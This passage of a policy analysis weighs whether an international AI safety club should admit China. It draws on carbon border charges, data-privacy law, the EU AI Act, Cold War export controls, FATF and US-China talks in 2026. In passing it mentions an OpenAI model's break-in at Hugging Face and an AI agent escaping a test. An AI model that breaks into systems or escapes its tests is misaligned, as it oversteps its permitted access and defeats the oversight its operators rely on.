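Brazil has opposed the charge while working with the EU on carbon markets. At the Belém conference it launched a coalition to make national carbon markets more compatible, which China and the EU joined. Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world's carbon markets?* reports that Brazil will chair a new body for this work, although its own market will not launch until 2030. A government that helps write the common accounting rules can make Europe more likely to recognise its carbon price.

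The next UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, tested how far developing countries would go over CBAM. It ended on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, blames the EU for insisting that the text mention moving away from fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead blames a small group that blocked such language, and says a majority refused a text without it.

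Both accounts identify fossil fuels as the central issue in the collapse, though they differ on who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung also report that many developing countries were willing to accept the agreement although it did little about CBAM. They disliked the charge, but not enough to give up everything else they wanted from the talks. A separate negotiation on the harm that climate policies can do to other countries also ended without consensus, so the complaint will come up again at later meetings.

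### What carries over to AI

The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) is the clearest support so far for the hope that conditional access can spread rules without dividing countries into blocs. But it had several advantages that an AI safety club would lack.

The most basic difference is that carbon emissions have a common unit and AI risks do not. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and an independent certifier can check a steel mill's fuel use and payment records. For AI, there is no agreed way to combine mixed results on cyberattack tests, such as GLM-5.2's, into one number, let alone one that also covers the risk of biological weapons or loss of control.

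When a steel producer provides no emissions data, the Commission can assign its steel a high default value under CBAM. An AI safety club would also struggle to copy this practice without a unit for measuring danger. It could treat an untested model as dangerous, but it would have to decide how dangerous, and a Chinese developer could reasonably distrust that decision.

CBAM's second advantage is that it rewards partial compliance. A government that charges companies an effective €10 a tonne gets a smaller deduction than one that charges €40, but it still gets one. Access to chips is often all or nothing, because a licence officer either approves a shipment or refuses it. Suppose full access to a club is worth 10 to a country, but meeting the full safety standard would cost it 12. The country would refuse. If the club also offered half the access, worth 5, for meeting a simpler standard that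 cost 3, the country would accept and gain 2. These numbers are invented, but a standard's last requirements, such as staffing an expert testing agency, may well be its most expensive.

A club could make access gradual by letting better-regulated countries buy more chips or use more capable models. The diffusion rule's caps on computing power show that export controls can set different limits for different countries. The approach is limited because, while halving a factory's emissions halves the damage they do, a developer that guards against theft but skips tests for biological weapons has not necessarily removed half the danger.

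Both systems are vulnerable to selective compliance. A steel company can send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, leaving its total emissions unchanged. Moreschi and Medinilla report that the proposed reform would tighten checks on this practice, known as resource shuffling. An AI developer could similarly submit a carefully tested model to the club and use a riskier one at home. Certifying whole states, as Trager and colleagues proposed, would help prevent this, but inspectors would need far more access than a CBAM certifier does.

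The most important difference for the question of blocs is that CBAM does not require exclusivity. India can pay the carbon charge, earn a deduction, keep selling steel to China and keep denouncing CBAM at BRICS, so *λ* is zero in the participation rule. The carbon case therefore supports a club with rules about safety alone. It is weak evidence about a club that makes countries drop Chinese suppliers or leave Chinese organisations, because Europe never tried that with carbon. The formal climate-club models also leave out such a requirement.

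The four countries are united on carbon but have taken different positions on AI. Brazil, South Africa and China joined the Chinese-led WAICO. India shares their grievance about Western conditions but signed with the US-led Pax Silica. All four are exporters facing the same carbon charge, but their interests in AI differ. China supplies models that the others can use, while India wants American investment and a place in supply chains that the US is trying to move away from China.

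But India has not cut itself off from the others on AI. In May 2026, three months after joining Pax Silica, it hosted the BRICS foreign ministers. According to NDTV, the meeting's published text committed members to carrying out their joint statement on global AI governance.

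## How China's data law came to resemble the GDPR, and what it shows for AI

In August 2021, China's legislature passed a privacy law that resembles the European Union's in structure and, in places, nearly matches its wording. The EU had offered China nothing in return, and there was no club to join. A rival can therefore adopt another bloc's rules without being offered membership. But the law did little to help data move between China and Europe.

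The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use information about people. China's counterpart is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL).

### How European rules spread

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) named the EU's power to set standards far beyond its borders without a treaty. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) distinguishes two forms of this effect. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because running several versions of a product would cost more. In the de jure form, foreign governments pass laws like the EU's.

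The first version can lead to the second, because local companies that already comply with EU rules may lobby for a similar law at home. Governments also copy the EU for convenience. Its rules are detailed and available in many languages, which saves work for a country with few experienced regulators.

Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The market must be too large for companies to give up, its regulators must be able to enforce rules, and its politicians must be willing to make strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical to make a separate product for each market.

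By the start of 2021, 145 countries had data privacy laws, most of them strongly influenced by the GDPR, according to a count cited in *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024). One reason for this influence is that the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. An adequacy decision works somewhat like club membership, since a country gets easier access to EU data by meeting a standard.

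### The two laws compared

Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, translated the whole Chinese law. Its main provisions have close European counterparts:

| Subject | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bases for using data | Six, including consent, contract and "legitimate interests" | Seven, including consent and contract, but not "legitimate interests" |
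| Individual rights | See, correct, delete and transfer data; object to fully automated decisions | Much the same; relatives can use some of these rights after a person's death |
| Reach abroad | Foreign organisations that serve people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Foreign organisations that serve people in China or analyse their activities there |
| Highest fines | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan (about €6 million) or 5 percent of annual revenue; up to 1 million yuan for managers |
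| Transfers abroad | Adequacy decision, standard contract or certification, with exceptions such as consent | Official security assessment, certification or standard contract, plus separate consent |

The difference in legal bases makes the Chinese law stricter for companies, at least on paper. A European company can use personal data without consent for a legitimate reason of its own, such as preventing fraud, unless the person's interests outweigh that reason. A Chinese company needs consent unless its use fits a purpose listed in the law, and only the state can add to the list.

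Some of the similarities are weak evidence of copying, because principles such as collecting no more data than necessary go back to international guidelines of 1980. The provision that applies the law outside China is better evidence. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (Li and Chen, 2023) traces its wording to the European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR and finds nothing similar in Chinese legislation before the 2020 draft of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). A Chinese law professor quoted in IPS Journal's *A Chinese law made in Europe* calls the law "inspired very much by GDPR".

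### State access, local storage and retaliation

The PIPL applies to state bodies, but they need not tell people about their use of data if doing so would impede their duties. Jia expects this exception to leave a large grey area around policing and national security. Li and Chen think the PIPL and the GDPR differ less here than they first appear to, because the GDPR also gives public authorities wide powers to use data for official tasks.

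They see a deeper difference in who enforces the rules. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that data protection authorities are independent. China's main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also an office of the Communist Party. If the security services misuse personal data, citizens have to rely on another part of the same party-state to stop them.

The Chinese law also requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies holding data on very large numbers of people, to store personal data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The GDPR restricts exports of personal data but does not generally require companies to store it in Europe.

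Three further articles deal with foreign governments and organisations. Companies need official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. The Cyberspace Administration can blacklist foreign organisations that violate citizens' data rights or endanger national security. If another country adopts discriminatory measures against China over personal data, China may respond in kind. DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects* noted the blacklisting and retaliation powers when the law was still a draft.

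These articles could affect an AI safety club. A foreign regulator investigating a Chinese developer might need records of how people had used its model, and Beijing could refuse to release them. If a club barred its members from sending personal data to Chinese developers, China would already have a legal basis to retaliate.

### Why Beijing borrowed European rules

Market access only partly explains why the PIPL resembles the GDPR. Li and Chen point out that China exports few digital services to the EU and had no realistic prospect of an adequacy decision, because European courts examine how much access a government has to personal data. Large American internet companies had mostly left China, so they were not there to lobby for European-style rules. But according to Jia, Chinese officials did worry about losing data flows as more countries passed similar laws, and local commentators defended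 the PIPL as following a global trend.

It is easier to document that a ready-made text was useful. China had protected privacy piecemeal through civil, criminal and consumer law. In the early 2000s, a government office commissioned a general data law from a team of scholars, but their draft stalled. Later drafts by a legislator in 2017 and an academic in 2019 also drew on foreign models. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the final drafters as the Party's cyberspace office and the legislature's legal staff. By then, the GDPR gave them a complete, well-regarded structure.

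Li and Chen compare this to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity to pick up speed and then continues towards its own destination. They argue that the GDPR helped Beijing pass a law quickly, but that China's aim of controlling its own part of the internet will determine how that law develops.

Jia explains the law mainly by public anger within China. The country had a thriving black market in personal data, and some local governments had abused the health codes that controlled people's movements during the pandemic. By 2021, a major Communist Party body was listing personal data violations as a risk to social stability. A privacy law let the national leadership present itself as the citizens' protector against criminals, greedy companies and careless local officials, while keeping its own surveillance powers.

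Much of Jia's evidence comes from official speeches, model court cases and state media, which would describe the law as protecting citizens whatever its real purpose. But enforcement also supports the argument, since many cases concern ordinary data theft, and pursuing them has no obvious value for national security. China also didn't need the law to build trust in online shopping. Its share of the world market had grown from under 1 percent to over 40 percent in about a decade, starting well before most of its privacy rules existed.

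Public anger best explains why Beijing wanted a privacy law in 2021, and the availability of the GDPR explains why so much of the text looks European. Security concerns explain most of the departures from the GDPR. Europe's carbon charge gave governments a direct financial reason to adapt, but China had no comparable reason to copy the GDPR.

### Enforcement and data flows

In July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion, mostly for breaking data laws. The motive is hard to separate from security concerns, because Didi's records could reveal where officials and business leaders travelled. Li and Chen, whose evidence runs to spring 2024, describe it as the only major fine and note that it was not based entirely on the PIPL. They found that the industry ministry did more routine work, such as inspecting mobile apps for illegal data collection.

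Individuals can sue under the law. In one case, a customer of the online retailer Vipshop sued for access to his data, and the court clarified what the right of access covers. But few such judgments are public, lawsuits against state bodies are rare, and courts tend to be lenient when a company's commercial interests are at stake. The central government has put some limits on local officials. For example, a national legislative office declared that local rules letting traffic police search drivers' phones were unlawful.

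China therefore adopted most of the GDPR's form and part of its function. Its law constrains companies and can discipline local governments, but it offers little protection against the central state, which is one of the things Europeans most want from the GDPR.

Data transfers at first became more complicated. China issued detailed rules for security assessments in 2022, and the following year Volkswagen's head in China asked Premier Li Qiang for clarity on transfers. New rules in March 2024 relaxed the requirements. Companies no longer needed an assessment or standard contract to send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year. Li and Chen attribute the relaxation to China's need for economic recovery and to its diplomacy, and they warn against reading it as movement towards the EU.

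Europe does not let data flow freely to China either. In May 2025, Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that European users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed it. China's GDPR-like privacy law was not enough, since Chinese authorities might still obtain the data under other laws.

The EU has applied the same condition to an ally. Its highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Under the earlier admission test for safety and political conditions, adequacy therefore depends mainly on a country's conduct. Japan and South Korea met the condition, but China would have to limit its own security services to do so.

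### Chinese developers under the EU's AI Act

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers, comply with the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these developers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those with the most advanced models.

No major Chinese developer had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by early September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Among American companies, Meta was also missing, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Not signing therefore does not prove that a developer belongs to a rival bloc.

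Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to prove compliance in some other way, while the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code.

The best Chinese models probably fall under the strictest part of the Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training operations multiplies the parameters a model uses per token by the number of training tokens, then by six. By that estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3.1 Pro is very likely above the threshold. The Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

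About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Chinese model developers did not sign it either, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company that Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) named among the signatories. According to the Huxiu article, a push into the European market could conflict with Beijing's limits on exporting advanced models, but staying out makes compliance more expensive for the developers.

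No Chinese developer is known to have changed a model because of the AI Act. The Commission has had stronger tools to demand such changes since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

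So far, the best-known targets are American. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the European Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). European authorities also worry that companies adopting cheap Chinese AI may not realise the risks, according to Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*.

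European regulators have acted against one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, under the GDPR. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In June, Berlin's authority reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google over data transfers to China. Europeans could still run DeepSeek's published models on their own computers.

The Commission would face the same difficulty if it ordered Moonshot to recall a model under the AI Act, since downloaded copies would remain. A fine may also be hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe.

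Pressure from European customers might work better. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Siemens has a reputation and a large European business to protect, so it has good reason to ask Alibaba for test results and documentation. If enough customers asked, Alibaba might prepare the documents once and use them worldwide, which would be a de facto Brussels effect.

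But companies can meet some AI rules in one market only. For example, they can easily switch on a chatbot filter just for European users. Training a second large model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about how developers train models could affect users everywhere. The Act's influence on Chinese products will depend partly on which kind of change it requires.

### China's own AI safety rules

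In January 2023, before the EU had adopted its AI Act, China began requiring labels on AI-generated images, voices and videos that could mislead people. A broader Chinese labelling rule took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. China's rules may still reflect European influence, since the European Commission had proposed requiring disclosure of deepfakes in 2021.

Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Before offering a public service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical document, the company tests the service with at least 1,000 questions sampled from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses the questions it should without refusing too many harmless ones.

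Many of the 31 risks in that document concern content, including challenges to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials apply it to political stability as well as dangerous technology. A chatbot could pass these tests and still help someone attack a computer network.

Chinese authorities have also begun to address more extreme dangers. A national AI safety framework from September 2024 covers the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as the loss of human control over AI. A revised version in 2025 gave these risks more attention. The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

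Companies have made commitments of their own. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and others. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises through a domestic industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models before release, but nobody outside the companies can easily check whether they do.

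Foreign pressure tied to access cannot explain much of this. Washington restricted chip exports to China over the same period, but it never offered to relax the restrictions in return for safety tests. Beijing had its own reasons to act, including curbing fraud, keeping political control and preventing accidents.

### Similar rules in separate blocs

This record makes a good case that AI rules can converge without a club. China and the EU both require labels for AI-generated content, and both make companies assess some systems before release. Chinese and American companies have promised similar tests. AI creates some of the same problems everywhere, and governments can freely read each other's solutions. Bradford argues that companies' standards can converge "in the midst of a great-power disagreement". If so, a club that excluded China might do little for safety and give Beijing a reason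 to distrust rules it would otherwise have copied.

The history of the PIPL is the main counterargument. Chinese and EU data laws now contain similar concepts and rights, yet personal data still faces barriers in both directions. The PIPL even added a power to retaliate. In terms of the four features of blocs, the rules became more alike but the links did not grow stronger. Two separate AI blocs could likewise both require "safety testing" and refuse to accept each other's results.

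Differences in how regulators apply the rules could also matter more for AI than for privacy. A narrow Chinese interpretation of a right to delete data mostly harms people in China. But if a Chinese assessor approves an open-weight model after testing mainly for political content, anyone in any country can download a model that nobody has properly checked for biological risks. Shared wording in the rules would give foreign governments little protection against that.

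The counterargument is stronger on trade and trust than on safety. Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability protects people in other countries even if no European regulator recognises it. Useful precautions can spread between blocs that remain separate, though other governments still need a way to check those precautions.

A club could in principle provide those checks, but the EU's adequacy decisions suggest where Beijing might refuse. The prospect of free data flows was not enough to make China limit its security services. An AI club that asked only about companies' tests would be seeking something China already partly requires. If it also wanted foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories, or limits on how the Chinese state uses AI, it would need to offer far more than the EU offered for data.

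## Admitting China or building a club against it

China has its own AI safety rules, but other governments have no reliable way to check whether its developers follow them. They might gain a way to do so if China belonged to the same safety club, but the United States and its allies would then have to agree on rules, and perhaps share benefits, with their main rival. Proposals for a club differ on whether China should help found it, join later or stay outside permanently.

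### Three designs

| | China as a founder | Allies first, China later | Lasting coalition against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Washington and Beijing accept common rules, then press others to follow | Allies set a standard, withhold chips and models from outsiders, and admit states that meet it | Allies deny China advanced chips and models whatever its safety rules |
| Main advocates | Scholefield and colleagues; the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence | Amodei; O'Keefe | Few as a safety design; American chip controls come closest |
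| Risk covered | Developers in both countries | Members' developers, and China's only if it joins | Members' developers, and Chinese military use of members' technology |
| Leverage lost | The threat of keeping China out | Exclusive access, once the club opens | The promise of entry as a reward for compliance |
| Likely counter-move | Bargaining for weak rules or more chips; secret violations | Better offers to swing states before the club grows | Chinese-made chips, separate standards and limits on mineral exports |

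Swing states would have the easiest choice if China joined the United States as a founding member, because Brazil or Kazakhstan could then adopt the club's rules without offending either power. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's climate model, having China among the founders also allowed the strictest universal standard. But either power could hold up the rules until it got something else it wanted. Beijing asked for looser chip controls in September and would probably ask again before admitting inspectors.

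*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes one of the most demanding agreements that would include China. The United States and China would cap the size of training runs, monitor large groups of chips and get other countries to do the same.

A club that starts with allies needs a believable promise to open later. Scarce chips give members a reason to delay opening, and China knows this. Amodei's June proposal makes that promise harder to believe because it combines safety tests with a defence pact that China could not join. The founders could make the promise more believable by publishing the entry test in advance and letting independent inspectors decide who has passed.

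The case for keeping China out permanently rests mostly on military power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also said the United States wants to "de-risk" its economic relationship with China without breaking it off.

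One likely Chinese counter-move to a club built against it is to restrict exports of rare earths, as China did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that a year later, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

### How much a club without China could achieve

Some supporters of Chinese membership argue that a club without China would be ineffective, because one careless developer anywhere could cause a disaster. A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to test this. Suppose developers in the club's countries have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, developers in China have the same chance, the two risks are independent, and strict rules cut either risk to 0.5 percent.

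| Situation | Risk from members' developers | Risk from China's developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No club | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Strict club without China | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Strict club without China, which then takes more risks | 0.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Strict club with China | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Weaker club with China | 1.25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |

In this example, a club without China removes more than a third of the risk, but it cannot bring the total below 2 percent, however strict its rules are. Even that reduction is lost if exclusion makes Chinese developers hurry and raises their risk to 3.5 percent. Admitting China reduces the total more than excluding it does, unless getting China to join requires a standard so weak that each side's risk stays above 1.25 percent.

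American developers probably account for more than half of the present risk of accidents during development, as the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face suggests, so strict rules among allies would cover much of that risk. But Chinese models are only three to eight months behind, and the same capabilities soon appear outside the club. A club without China would mainly give its members time to find and fix problems first.

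### CoCom, nuclear non-proliferation and the Financial Action Task Force

The United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through CoCom, which operated from 1949 to 1994. It had no treaty, and every member could block a decision. The restrictions probably slowed Soviet computing, but central planning also held the industry back, and the two effects are hard to separate. Some companies also evaded the restrictions. In 1987 the public learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

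From 1952, CoCom's members banned the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, and other members followed. A long-term coalition against China could weaken in the same way if one member decided its companies were losing too much business. CoCom offers no evidence about spreading safety rules, because it had no safety standard for Moscow to meet.

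The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a joint project of rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty and joined only in 1992. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded some allies to do without a bomb. The treaty also had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

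Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and Moscow particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany. They limited their own arsenals in separate agreements. Washington and Beijing might likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists than on limiting their own laboratories.

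CoCom and the treaty coexisted for a quarter of a century. The United States denied the Soviet Union advanced computers while cooperating with it against the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington could therefore share safety rules with China and keep its chip controls. It could not then offer chips as a reward for joining, so each side would benefit mainly from the other's restraint.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, is the closest precedent for admitting a rival later. Its first blacklist, in June 2000, included Russia and an American ally, Israel. Russia changed its laws, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. China joined in 2007, and a Chinese official was FATF's president from 2019 to 2020. In 2021 FATF put Turkey, a member of both FATF and NATO, on its list of countries under increased monitoring.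 By the earlier admission test, FATF resembles a safety club much more than American chip policy does, because it has admitted rivals and listed allies that fell short.

In a 2019 article and the book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries became significantly more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard. Banks around the world, rather than FATF itself, imposed most of the financial cost by moving money and services away from listed countries. Those countries' own banks then lobbied their governments for new laws.

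An AI club could publish a similar list, but it would work only if companies acted on it. Insurers might charge more to cover systems from a listed country, and cloud providers might refuse to host them. Chinese companies would be more likely to follow the list if China were a member, which is a practical reason to admit China that doesn't depend on trust. However, Morse's strongest evidence is about laws, and a country can pass a good law on testing AI without having anyone able to run the tests.

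### Would admission weaken the club?

Opponents of admission fear that China would dilute the standards, but FATF's history is fairly reassuring. In 2012, when China was already a member, FATF added rules on financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Membership did give China a chance to protect its friends, and in February 2018 it reportedly resisted putting Pakistan on the monitoring list. It soon dropped its objection, and Pakistan was added that June.

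AI standards might be harder to protect from dilution, because China and the United States both have large AI industries that strict rules would slow. Standards could also be diluted without China's involvement. The June statement that 35 governments signed with the United States favoured light regulation, and China had no part in writing it.

The fear that membership would expose secrets is better founded. FATF assessors read laws and interview officials, but an AI inspector might see a model's weights or training methods. A Chinese inspector could pass these to a Chinese company, and Beijing would worry about American inspectors for the same reason. Letting each country inspect itself, as Trager and colleagues propose, would avoid this, but each rival would then have to trust the other's inspectors.

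Admission could also reward non-compliance. If China received a founder's seat and better access before changing anything, the other members would have given up their best means of persuading it to change. FATF avoided this with Russia by requiring the reforms first. A founding agreement could also avoid it by granting each benefit only after China met a particular obligation, and by letting members withdraw the benefit later. The objection doesn't apply to a club that gives China no chips, because that club would have given nothing in advance.

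### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to start government talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the two governments' regular trade consultations. China's commerce ministry confirmed the session on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no details. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week and said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

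After Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, each government published a list of results. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House list includes both but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese text schedules the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American text "by November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

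Neither government's published wording defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Without a definition, the two sides might disagree about whether an AI agent's escape from a test is an incident. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which could matter if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack.

It is unclear whether the planned November dialogue took place. On 8 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn. On 10 November, Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in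 Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December neither government was known to have confirmed a separate session of experts.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails at the Shenzhen meeting and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither government is known to have published a text that uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" or lists any, so the report is weak evidence of an agreement on safety rules.

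The understanding on military AI is better sourced, though still only from one side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" by AI. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", a much narrower category. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears to go beyond nuclear weapons, but neither agreement has a public method of verification.

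The two countries also continued to compete. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said NVIDIA's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips stayed unresolved. Also on 16 November, Beijing responded to the ten-state San Francisco Declaration by warning against "closed, exclusive small circles", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

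Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes Trump telling foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A binding club with China would therefore have to overcome both American and Chinese reluctance. Beijing also has a reservation about a two-country arrangement. When asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for the world, a Chinese spokesperson repeated that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

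These contacts resemble the Cold War combination of limited cooperation and technology controls more than they resemble either extreme design. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to test models, limit training runs or admit inspectors. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Proposals for the next steps

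While Xi was visiting the United States, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that countries start with limited agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

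Washington and Beijing started with Amodei's last step, a warning channel, at least between themselves. This makes sense because the channel does not require either side to give anything up. If one government stays silent about an accident, the other is no worse off than it was without the channel. A ban on biological weapons work would require more trust, since a laboratory can study the same capability for defence. Altman's promise to slow down raises a similar problem, because a rival cannot see whether OpenAI has slowed or has just stopped announcing its progress.

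A different approach is to agree now on what to do if the danger grows, as in the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025. The treaty would place any training run above a set amount of computation under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and how its developer protects against theft and makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could halt development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

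The condition helps governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is to sign the same agreement. Officials who think a loss of control is very unlikely can sign because they believe the institutes will never order a halt, while those who think it likely get a procedure ready in advance. Both would have to accept audits from the start, however, and even audits require some access to rivals' laboratories.

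The arrangement is weakest when the institutes order a halt, because the leading developer would lose the most by stopping and its government might dispute the evidence. If American testers reported a danger just as a Chinese model was about to take the lead, Beijing would suspect a trick. The members would need to agree beforehand on which test results justify a halt, and testers from both sides would have to be able to reproduce those results. The authority to order halts would also give the institutes far more power than today's institutes have, since governments created those mainly to evaluate models.

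### What verification would have to show

The amount of verification depends on the rule:

| Shared rule | What a rival must be able to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Little in advance | Agreeing on what counts as an incident |
| Test models before release | That testers used the agreed tests, and that the released model is the one they tested | Keeping the weights of closed models secret |
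| License, limit or halt large training runs | Where the large groups of chips are, and what they have computed | Finding undeclared chips |

Testing before release is partly feasible, because outsiders can already test open-weight models, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. For a closed model, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, and inspectors could later check it against the model in use. The test could run on the developer's premises, on equipment both governments had examined, with only the scores leaving the building.

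Limits on training are much harder to check. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, and satellites or electricity records might reveal it. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, needs a tenth of the chips and about 4 megawatts. A government could hide that in an ordinary industrial building. As training methods improve, a smaller hidden site can also produce a more dangerous model.

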